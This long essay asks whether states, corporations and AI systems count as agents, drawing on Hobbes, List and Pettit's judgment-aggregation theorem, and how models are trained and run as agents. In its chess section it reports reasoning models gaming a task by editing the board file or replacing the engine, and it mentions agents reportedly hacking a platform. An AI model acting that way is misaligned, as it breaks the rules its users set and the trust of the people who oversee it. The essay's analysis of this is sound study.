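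Ease of copying may well help explain why modern states have spread across the world, but it is a weaker reason for denying that Rome was an artificial agent. Whether something pursues goals doesn't depend on whether it can be copied. If engineers built a single AI system and then lost the plans, it would still be an AI system.

Rome also seems to have had much of the mechanism that Hobbes describes. Skinner points to the Roman law of agency and to Cicero, who wrote that a magistrate bears the person of the city. Hobbes echoes Cicero's language when he writes of the *persona civitatis*, the person of the state. Roman consuls served for a year and the republic went on without them, so it too could act through a series of replaceable people. Rome even founded colonies modelled on itself. Runciman could reply that these colonies remained part of Rome, whereas Denmark and South Korea are independent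 of each other. Because that difference concerns how states spread rather than how they act, it does not make modern states the first artificial agents, though it does give him a good reason to start his history of the modern world in the seventeenth century.

### Whether the state itself acts

Hobbes thought a representative could speak for almost anything, including a child, a hospital, a pagan god or a bridge. A bridge cannot authorise anyone, so its owner appoints an overseer. The overseer can manage property and go to court in the bridge's name, even though nobody thinks the bridge wants anything. Like a bridge, the state cannot appoint its own representative, and scholars disagree about what kind of person that makes it.

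In 1999 Skinner called Hobbes's state a "purely artificial" person, as a bridge is, but not a fictitious one. When an actor plays Agamemnon, the audience only pretends that Agamemnon is speaking, whereas what an authorised overseer does for a bridge truly counts as the bridge's act. Skinner argued that, in the same way, we speak literally when we say that the state makes laws.

Runciman replied in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000) that the state is a person by fiction. It cannot authorise the sovereign's acts, so those acts become the state's own only because people treat them that way. But he held that the state is also a person in the real world, and the hundred-year bond shows how both could be true. Skinner later changed his mind, and by 2013 he was calling the state a *persona ficta*, or fictional person. In *Hobbes and the Concept of the State* (2018), he described the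 sovereign as representing the person "by Fiction" of the state.

Hobbes's text does not settle the matter. He says that nobody can represent things like bridges until there is a civil government, yet a state can hardly need a government to exist before it does. Marko Simendić, in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth* (2018), objects to both Skinner and Runciman, pointing out that Hobbes compares the commonwealth to an artificial man and an artificial god, but never to an artificial or fictitious person. In his view, the commonwealth also includes the multitude, the living people disposed to act in certain ways.

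In *The two faces of personhood*, Fleming argues that Hobbes uses "person" both for a representative and for whoever or whatever is represented, an ambiguity he thinks most scholars have missed. An estate agent is a person in the first sense, and her client is a person in the second. Fleming argues that the state is a person only in the second sense. It is a character, like Robin Hood, who does things in a film only because an actor does them. Hobbes says that a commonwealth has no will except that of whoever holds sovereign power.

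In *Rilla on Leviathan on a Leash (3)*, Jerónimo Rilla raises an objection to Fleming's book. He argues that the state must have a will of its own, because a sovereign can represent it badly. Fleming replies that an actor can also play Robin Hood badly, even though Robin Hood has no will of his own. He adds that Hobbes had good reason not to give the state a will of its own, because rebels could have appealed to it against the sovereign.

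Fleming also argues that attribution transfers acts but not intentions. Suppose a client who doesn't care about colour hires an estate agent who likes red houses, and she buys him one. He has bought a red house without intending it to be red. Similarly, if a soldier deliberately kills a civilian, the killing may be an act of the state, but the intention remains the soldier's. A state can therefore owe compensation for a wrong without being guilty of it.

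This is a bigger problem for Runciman than the word "fiction". An agent acts towards ends. The client at least wanted a house, but the state as Fleming describes it wants nothing. If he is right, Hobbes's mechanism creates something that can own acts and debts but is not an agent. Runciman writes that Hobbes called the state an artificial person because of its ability "to act in its own right", but a bridge with an overseer is also a person under the same rules.

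To show that the state is an agent, Runciman has to look beyond the mask to the organisation of people who act in its name. He partly does this when he says that the mask and the human being behind it together form a creature we cannot reduce to either. A treasury that keeps repaying a loan under twenty successive ministers seems to pursue an end that belongs to none of them. A sceptic will answer that each minister chose to go on paying, but that choice came with the office, and most of them probably never considered stopping.

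### Where the decision comes from

Runciman says that even if the state does have ends, its decision-making will be "recognisably human", for better and for worse. When a king declares war, he makes the choice in his own head. The choice is then attributed to the state, and the army carries it out. Hobbes's state is therefore no counterexample to Harari, since a person still makes the decision. A program that picks a listener's next song is almost the reverse case, since no person makes the selection and very little depends on it.

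Hobbes also allowed the sovereign to be an assembly, which forms a single will by majority vote. Humans cast every vote, but the result is less obviously any one person's decision, and a group may even reach a judgement that none of its members holds. Skinner notes that Hobbes never explains how an assembly can itself act as one person to represent the state. Fleming thinks that if Hobbes's theory contains any group agents, they are these assemblies and not the states they represent.

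## How a corporation can decide what none of its members believes

Majority voting gives Hobbes's assembly a single will. It works well for one question, because the group takes whichever view most members hold. But when a decision depends on several questions, voting can commit a group to something every member thinks is wrong.

Suppose a company's three directors have agreed to close a plant only if it is likely to go on losing money, another plant has room for its orders, and the company can afford redundancy pay. Each director thinks two of these conditions hold and the other does not.

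| | Will it go on losing money? | Can another plant take its orders? | Can the company afford redundancy pay? | Should it close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three directors, judging alone, would keep the plant open. But if the board votes on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the board then closes the plant under its policy.

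### Voting on the reasons or on the result

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes the same pattern among three workers who own their company. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Most agree that the danger is serious, most that the guard would work, and most that they could bear the loss of pay, yet nobody favours giving up the pay rise.

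A group can vote on the conclusion or on the premises. If the board votes on the conclusion, each director weighs the conditions privately and only the votes on closure count, so the plant stays open. If it votes on the premises, the board settles each condition by majority and the conclusion follows from the results, so the plant closes. Voting on the conclusion gives the outcome the directors want, but the board cannot explain its decision. If a trade union asked which condition had failed, the board could not name one, because for each condition, most directors think it holds. Voting on the premises gives the board a consistent set of reasons for a closure that no director supports.

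Legal scholars noticed the problem first, in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach. Another thinks his conduct would have been a breach but finds no valid contract. The third finds both. The court then has a majority for a valid contract, a majority for a breach and a majority against liability.

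### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that changing the size of the majority does not solve the problem. They considered every possible rule for turning members' judgements into a group's judgements, and asked whether any could meet three conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent (universal domain).
- It treats members equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap opinions (anonymity).
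- It treats questions equally. The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question (systematicity).

The group's judgements must also be rational. For every claim, the group must accept either the claim or its negation, but not both, and it must accept whatever follows logically from its other judgements. According to the theorem, no rule can meet all these conditions once two or more people have to judge two independent claims and whether both are true.

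The court case shows why. If a rule treats judges equally and questions equally, only the number of judges who accept a claim can matter. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two that there was a breach, and two that these claims are not both true, so the court must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because a court that rejects "not both" has to accept the two claims it has also rejected. The proof extends to larger odd-numbered groups by adding pairs of people who disagree about everything. In even-numbered groups, a tie is enough to cause the contradiction.

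Real groups reach consistent positions by giving up one of the conditions. Groups that vote on premises give up the equal treatment of questions, which List and Pettit admit is the condition most open to dispute. Other groups give up the equal treatment of members by letting someone settle conflicts. List and Pettit think many corporations do this implicitly, by giving directors the authority to keep the company's positions consistent unless shareholders revolt.

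A group can also require more than a simple majority. With four questions to settle, List and Pettit's formula sets the threshold at more than three-quarters of the votes, so a board of three would have to be unanimous. The directors would then agree to keep the plant open without taking a position on any of the conditions.

The problem does not arise if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are on one side and those who say no are on the other. Majority voting then gives the views of the person in the middle, so the group believes what one of its members believes. A board whose directors see the business in much the same way may therefore seldom face the problem.

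### Who decided to close the plant?

On another board, all three directors might reject the first condition and accept the other two. They would also unanimously oppose closure, but their plant would stay open even if they voted on the conditions. The directors of both boards give the same answers about closing, yet only one board closes its plant, so we can't always work out a group's judgement on a question from its members' judgements on that question.

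This is the strongest evidence for what List and Pettit call a group agent, an organised group that forms and acts on its own judgements and aims. It also helps Runciman, who finds it "strange and puzzling" that a group could have ideas separate from those of its members. He is wary of group minds because people have used the idea to silence individuals by telling them that the group thinks otherwise. But in the example, three people, nine votes and a rule are enough to produce a judgement that none of the three holds, without a group mind. That weakens Harari's reply that corporations still have humans on their boards, since none of these humans judged that the plant should close.

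However, human directors still decided every vote, and they can see that the votes are leading to closure. They can drop the rule and vote directly on closure instead. Any one of them can also save the plant by voting against a condition she accepts. If Director A votes against the first condition, it fails by two votes to one. The plant closes only if all three directors follow a procedure whose result they dislike.

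The counting itself also fails Harari's stricter condition for a decision, which requires a choice that nobody laid down or foresaw. The directors laid down the rule, and anyone could work out the result by hand, as with Robodebt. If the board decides anything, the directors and the procedure decide it together.

The directors have less chance to step in when the votes are months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier promises have nearly settled the answer. A company's board might likewise vote on three conditions for closing a plant, one per quarter, perhaps with different directors present each time. The board could still reopen the earlier questions, but only if somebody noticed the problem and was willing to do it.

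The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez denies that any of this makes the corporation an agent. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, calls this the strongest sustained objection to corporate agency. Velasquez argues that a corporation's acts always originate in its members, and that the corporation only shapes and carries out their intentions. In his view, beliefs and intentions literally exist only in conscious minds, so a group has them only in an "as if" sense. He could say that the three directors intended to follow their policy, and that the closure came from that intention.

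That is a reasonable account of how the closure began, but it includes no one who thought closing was right. Harari also can't easily use the objection, since he thinks AI decides without being conscious.

### List's comparison with AI

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that organised groups and AI systems are agents of a similar kind, and that both can have beliefs and aims and act on them. He thinks the "hardware" that supports agency is biological in animals, electronic in AI systems and social in companies, where people and procedures do the work that circuits do in a computer. He therefore suggests that we can regard group agents as special cases of AI. Both combine information from several sources, as a board does when it turns nine votes into one policy, and both need the result to be consistent as a whole.

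List's main argument that groups really are agents comes from social science. Economists explain firms' behaviour by assuming they pursue profit, and scholars of international relations explain the Cold War as a contest between two strategic players. If we can't make sense of a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, just as we believe in gravity because physical explanations rely on it. The argument does not cover every group. Pedestrians who happen to share a street are not an agent, and neither are workers who go on strike together.

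List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical description works just as well. The board of three directors seems to fail too, since nine votes and a rule completely explain the plant's closure. The case is better for a company with a hundred thousand employees, where nobody could list all the judgements behind a decision to leave a market. The plant example shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, but it is weak evidence that the group is an agent.

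List also recognises a difference between groups and AI systems. People make up a group agent, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist. A company cannot act unless some of its members act, but an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. The impossibility theorem matters for companies because it rules out the simplest version of the view that a group is nothing more than its members, which someone might infer from the fact that members' attitudes determine the group's. The theorem has no counterpart for AI because nobody's attitudes determine an AI system's in this way, although its designers influence them.

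The difference may explain a puzzling remark in the 2021 paper. Writing about AI in medicine, finance and war, List says that we are dealing with "artefacts as genuine decision-makers, perhaps for the first time in human history", which is very close to Harari's claim. But if a corporation is an AI system on social hardware, and people made it, then artefacts were making decisions long before computers. List may have meant only devices. By 2025 he was calling corporations "another class of artificial agents", which is closer to Runciman's view.

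### Replies to List

List uses his comparison to consider who should be responsible when AI causes harm. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but no individual bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm. List argues that holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap. He expects similar gaps with AI, and proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can make moral judgements and answer for them, or if someone else takes on the responsibility.

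*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a direct reply to List, argues that this demand is too strict. A medical system might diagnose illness better than doctors without being a moral agent, and banning it would lead to more deaths. Making someone liable for all its errors would burden people who, by List's own account, are not fully responsible. No-fault insurance could compensate patients instead.

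The reply also questions the comparison between AI and companies. A board controls a company, but nobody has equivalent control over a medical tool that keeps changing after it is sold. Programmers can't fully predict the changes, and the hospital that bought the tool may not notice them all. A company also has members, some of whom agreed to take on responsibility, whereas an AI system has no members. These points make AI look more independent than a corporation, which fits Harari's view. But the contrast assumes that boards have real control, and the ferry company shows that they can have little in practice.

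*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly argues that people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. The plant closure is easy to trace in this sense, because the minutes record who cast each of the nine votes on the conditions. But none of those voters favoured closing the plant. Tracing a decision tells us whom to question about it, but it doesn't show that any of those people made it.

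*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that robots could have every capacity a moral agent needs and still lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because of the history that formed their character. List, who cites this as a contrary view, compares an AI system's designers to parents, who help form their children's characters but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison is rather generous to designers, since parents cannot specify in advance what their child will want. Founders who write a company's purpose into its constitution come closer to doing that, so an argument from history could count against corporations too.

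Fourie objects that List treats agency mainly as a moral matter, although an act can have legal consequences even if no moral agent performed it. He considers corporations' legal agency conventional and their moral agency contested, and calls both controversial for an individual AI system. The criticism is only partly fair, because List's basic definition of an agent does not mention morality. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's philosophical theory with the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's experimental research on how individuals coordinate their intentions.

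### Boards that serve one goal

Some company lawyers think human directors already have so little to decide that replacing them with AI would change little. Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, traces this back to 1657, when a new charter gave the English East India Company permanent capital. From then on, she argues, its governors had to serve the shareholders' capital, which the company held separately, rather than the shareholders themselves. She also borrows a definition under which anything artificial has AI if it can weigh options and choose between them, and points out that this fits a modern company quite well.

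A board can't have a conscience as an individual does, because its directors work under constraints that Watson sets out in Oxford Law Blogs' *Artificial Persons in the AI Age*. Directors owe legal duties to the company and feel pressure to maximise its value. They spend only part of their time on its business and do not bring all their knowledge and values to the role. Shareholders will tolerate good works only as far as these help the company's reputation, its investment or its value.

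If she is right, the humans on the board matter much less than Harari supposes. But her argument depends on the directors having a single goal. She cites William Allen, a former Delaware judge, who distinguished two ideas of the corporation. In the first, it is the shareholders' property, and directors manage it to increase the shareholders' wealth. In the second, it is a social institution, and directors also owe something to the other people it affects. Directors have more to decide under the second idea because they have to weigh several interests against one another.

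The law generally gives directors wide discretion. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. They must also consider employees, the community and the environment. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies register, presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, and they seldom overturn a business decision unless a challenger can show otherwise.

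Directors can even turn down a change that looks profitable. In the 1960s a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball club sued because its directors refused to install floodlights for night games, which he said was costing the club money. He claimed that the club's president thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeal court rejected the case in 1968 because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

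The three directors considering the plant also owe the same duty to the same company, yet they disagree about its losses, its spare capacity and what it can afford. They cannot answer any of those questions from their duty to promote the company's success alone. An AI system with the same goal would have to make judgements about them too, so having a single goal does not make the decision automatic for the directors or the AI.

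Watson's argument about shareholder pressure is stronger than her argument about legal duty. She argues that shareholders ultimately control a company because they have rights under its constitution and can collectively withdraw their capital and wind it up. Directors who fear them may behave as if the law required the highest possible profit. The philosopher Kendy Hess, whom List quotes, answers the suspicion that corporations are only puppets of outside forces by arguing that they respond to reasons through their own mechanisms. Both views may be true of the same company, since investors can press a board to close a plant while its own procedures determine whether it does. But a director who votes for closure because she fears the shareholders is still making a choice, since the law does not require her to vote that way.

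## How an AI system reaches a decision and how far it is its own

A company's minutes record how each director voted, and a court can ask the directors why. Nobody can trace an AI system's decision in that way, because it depends on billions of numbers that no person wrote. To judge whose decision it is, we need to know how those numbers are set and what happens when someone uses the system.

### How developers train a model

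The AI systems that now carry out tasks for people are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and predict what comes next. A model starts as a huge set of random numbers, called weights. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and repeatedly show the model a passage with the next word hidden. The model gives every possible word a probability. For "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Sydney" 40 per cent and "Canberra", the hidden word, 10 per cent. A program then calculates which small change to each weight would have made "Canberra" more likely, and makes those changes. After a vast number of such corrections, the model predicts text well, and it has picked up grammar, facts and some ways of reasoning because they help it predict.

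People choose the training text and write the program that adjusts the model's weights, but they don't choose the weights themselves and can't tell from them what the model has learned.

A model with only this training continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers and reward replies that people like. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, Google used reinforcement learning with data on problem-solving and theorem-proving, gave the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and filtered its data for safety and quality.

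Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets the right answer in two of them. Training then makes what the model wrote in those two attempts a little more likely, including any steps that did not help. The developers specified the answer but not how to reach it. If the model guessed one of the answers, or found it in a file it was not supposed to open, training makes that behavior more likely too unless someone notices.

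The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a simple reward can produce a wide range of behaviour. It trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and a fixed layout. The model's success rate on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It also began to write longer chains of reasoning, recheck earlier steps and switch methods when the first one failed, although nobody at DeepSeek had told it to do these things. Its earlier training data included a lot of text in which people check their work, so the reward probably strengthened existing habits more than it created new ones, but no engineer decided when the model should recheck a step.

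Officials wrote Robodebt's rule directly, whereas AI developers only pick a test, and training strengthens whatever passes it. Developers can predict that the model will do well on similar tests, but they know much less about what it will do in situations the tests did not cover.

### How a model becomes an agent

A trained model does nothing until someone runs it. If a user asks it a question, it writes an answer and stops. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software tools. Engineers make one by putting a model inside an ordinary program that runs a loop. The program gives the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes its reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the record. The model then reads the updated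 record and writes the next command. The loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished, the run reaches a limit on time or cost, or someone stops it.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to find out why her website rejects some orders. The agent reads the error log and sees that all the rejected orders came from customers with an apostrophe in their names. It opens the file that checks names, changes a line and runs the site's tests. One test fails, so the agent sets out to repair it too. The shopkeeper chose the task, and whoever set up the agent chose which files it could change. But nobody told it to look for apostrophes, and the shopkeeper may not know that the test exists, so repairing it was never her aim.

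People can make choices during the loop as well as before and after it. The shopkeeper could require the agent to ask before changing any file, so she would have to approve the new line. Her approval would mean little if she couldn't read code. If she only reads the agent's report at the end, it is too late to refuse the change, although she may be able to undo it.

The program usually picks each word partly at random, using the probabilities the model gives, so the same agent may handle the same task differently on another day. But training has already made useless commands very unlikely, so the random choice is mostly among actions that have some prospect of working. A person who could reasonably begin a job in either of two ways may also pick one for no particular reason.

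### Cheating at chess

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky behaviour in AI agents, tested what models do when fair play would probably fail. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. A model that kept to the rules was almost certain to lose. Each model could type commands on the computer that ran the game, and that computer stored the position of the pieces in an ordinary file.

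Some models tried to change the file, copy moves from a second Stockfish or replace their opponent with a weaker program. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 45 of its 122 games (37 per cent) and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 of 74 (15 per cent). o1-preview won seven games by cheating, and R1 won none that way. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried to cheat only after the researchers hinted that normal play would not work. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) also lists o3, a later OpenAI model, among those that cheated without a hint.

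In one game that TIME magazine described, o1-preview was losing when it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file containing the position in its own favour, and the engine resigned. The researchers had set the aim of winning, but o1-preview chose the means and adopted an immediate aim, changing the file, that nobody had given it.

The experiment made cheating tempting. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* contrasts it with studies in which a model does not have to choose between honesty and reaching its goal. The instructions also did not forbid changing files, so a model could have read the task as a puzzle about computers. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often AI agents cheat in ordinary work. They are better evidence of who made the choice, because models with the same instructions and tools behaved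 differently, and even o1-preview did not try to cheat in most of its games.

Unlike Facebook's feed, which could not reconsider its goal, o1-preview had to work out what the instruction to win allowed, as an official has to interpret a vague order. It chose an interpretation that suited a losing player and that few people who asked for a game of chess would have accepted.

The developers still had a great deal of influence. Palisade also tested o1 and o3-mini, two newer OpenAI models, and neither cheated without a hint. OpenAI may have trained them differently or added safeguards, but the experiment could not establish the reason. A company that can change how its models tend to behave between versions shares responsibility for what they do, even if it never picks a particular move.

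Similar behaviour has occurred outside games, most notably in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, describes how AI agents at OpenAI coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning strengthened the misbehaviour or whether it emerged unexpectedly.

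### How much work people hand over

An agent's freedom to choose its means matters more when people give it longer and more important tasks. The best figures on such tasks come from AI companies, which use AI to develop more AI. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a disagreement about this practice that resembles the one over whether AI is an "agent" or a "tool". Some observers expect AI research to become fully automated, while others see only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

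METR measures how long the tasks are that AI models can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If skilled programmers need four hours for such tasks, the model's horizon is four hours, even if it finishes in ten minutes. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software work, double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year.

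The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the testers were consistently faster or slower than typical workers, the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon might be about four hours or 23.

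A time horizon measures what a model can do on a test, which may be very different from what people can safely leave to it at work. Few employers would give a model a job it fails half the time unless they could easily check the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

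Models also do worse when no program can check the answer. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This is roughly what one would expect from reinforcement learning, which needs outputs that can be scored. This weakness matters for Harari's claim because many of the decisions he worries about, such as whom to send to prison, have no answer that a program could check.

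In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Google instead measured human involvement, and about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The two companies' figures are closer than they look, because the companies can classify the same work differently. If Claude planned and wrote a program but an engineer corrected its course once, Anthropic could say that Claude had led the work, while Google's method would count the same change as needing a human.

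Both figures differ from the share of code that AI writes. AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code and human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. A model can write most of a program after an engineer has made all the important choices about it, just as a secretary can type every word of a letter without deciding what it says.

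Choosing what to try next is closer to deciding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions, and that Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. The article says the test was whether Claude could pick a better next step than the researcher, but it describes the scores as how often Claude matched the researcher's judgement. These are different achievements, since a model that always agreed with the researcher would never improve on her choice.

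AI agents at Google DeepMind now control part of the laboratory's computing power and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). The laboratory has not said how much computing power they control. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the work on Gemini, said that people can still see the agents' reasoning and that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, remains far away. An agent that picks an experiment is choosing an immediate aim as well as a means, though people chose the purpose of building a better Gemini.

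How much all this changes the pace of research is less clear. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development in October. In November, Kavukcuoglu nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He seems to have meant AI that helps scientists build its successors, a much weaker condition than AI that builds them alone. METR thought AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reported. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check that estimate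 properly. Faster research is also poor evidence that an AI system is making the decisions, since a faster calculator speeds up research too.

Researchers who studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude found that people were delegating consequential tasks in more than half of them, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). But delegating a task does not always mean delegating the decision. Someone who asks Claude to draft a letter of resignation can still decide not to send it.

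### AI as a social technology

Some scholars think it is a mistake to ask how much an AI system decides. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that the debate about large models as intelligent agents is "fundamentally misconceived". They see these models mainly as a new way for people to use information others have accumulated, best compared with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies.

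Their case starts with the source of a model's abilities. When someone asks a model how to treat a burn, the answer draws on what doctors and patients have written. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, points out that ideas always pass from one mind to another through something outside both, such as speech, diagrams or dances. He thinks language models change how this happens, as writing and printing did, and calls them "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

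The comparison with markets and bureaucracies explains why a model can seem to know more than any person does. The price of copper reflects what thousands of miners, builders and traders know, although none of them knows it all. A census reduces millions of lives to a few categories that officials can use. Both are useful because they leave out almost everything, but they can mislead for the same reason. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of writing into something people can consult, and it can rearrange that material into a new poem or plan. People call the market nervous without believing that it has feelings, but they find it harder not to attribute feelings to a program that converses in the first person.

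Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, has also compared models with children. In experiments with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she asked children, adults and language models to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is the object most closely associated with a compass, but a teapot with a round base works better. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the models chose it less often. The researchers concluded that models are good at passing on what people already know but worse at discovering something new. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can discover.

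Farrell and Shalizi repeat the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), after AI agents had come into wide use. They call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making", and expect AI to be another stage in a long Industrial Revolution. Their view directs attention to the people who gain and lose from the technology and the institutions that might control it, whereas talk of an AI's intentions can distract from both.

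The argument against calling AI an agent is strongest for a model that nobody has put into a loop. Such a model is a file of weights that people consult, and calling it an agent makes little more sense than calling an encyclopedia one. But once engineers connect a model to tools and give it a task, it makes changes that nobody chose and adjusts its next step to the results. Unlike an encyclopedia, it can read about a losing chess position and then alter the board.

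Farrell and Shalizi could answer that even the cheating came from human culture, since the models were trained on many stories about people who cheat and instructions for editing files. That is probably true, but where an idea came from does not determine who chose to use it. A lawyer learns nearly all her arguments from other lawyers and still decides which one to make in court. Reinforcement learning further weakens the comparison with a library, because it strengthens behavior that works in a task whether or not anyone has written it down.

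Those who deny that AI systems are agents have a stronger case when they argue that the systems are not self-motivated. The agents in Palisade's experiment did not choose to play chess, and DeepMind's agents did not decide on their own that a new Gemini model was needed. If an agent must set its own final purposes, these systems do not qualify, but neither do the many officials who choose only the means.

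The comparisons Farrell and his colleagues make also give uneven support to their conclusion that AI is not an agent. Likeness to a market is a reason to doubt that AI is an agent, because a market has no task and no procedure for settling on one course. But if List and Pettit are right that an organised group can form judgements and aims of its own, likeness to a bureaucracy gives no such reason. Someone who accepts their theory could agree that AI resembles a bureaucracy and conclude that both are agents.

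## Which tests of agency states, corporations and AI pass

People who call something an agent may have any of five requirements in mind:

- **Attribution:** people count certain acts as its own.
- **Beliefs and aims:** the best explanation of its behaviour is that it wants something and takes the world to be a certain way.
- **Adaptation:** it would act differently if its actions had different effects.
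- **Unattended action:** no human judgement comes between the information it receives and what it does.
- **Answerability:** it can give reasons for what it did and face consequences.

A printed book fails all five. States, corporations and AI agents each pass some of them, and Harari and Runciman rely on different ones.

### Whose act it is

If a book libels someone, the victim sues the author or the publisher, because the words count as theirs. A state passes the attribution test because its ministers are authorised to sign for it, so their signatures bind the country. A corporation passes because the law lets it own property, owe money and go to court in its own name.

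But something can pass the test of legal personhood without doing anything. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A newborn can own a house but can't sell it, so an adult has to act for the baby, much as an overseer acts for Hobbes's bridge.

An AI agent is nearly the opposite case. It can do a great deal, but its acts generally count as someone else's. If it books a flight, for example, the airline will expect the customer to pay.

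### Beliefs and aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing whether something has beliefs and aims by assuming that it does, working out what it would sensibly do, and seeing whether it does that. He called this taking the intentional stance. If a neighbour looks at dark clouds and goes back indoors, we can predict that she will come out with an umbrella, without knowing anything about her brain. The method doesn't help with a volcano, which we understand better through physics. In a passage List quotes, Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system.

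That seems to make agency depend on who is watching. List prefers to treat successful prediction as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence, an example from his later paper, is evidence that someone can drive but not the ability itself. On his account, which draws on his work with Pettit, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

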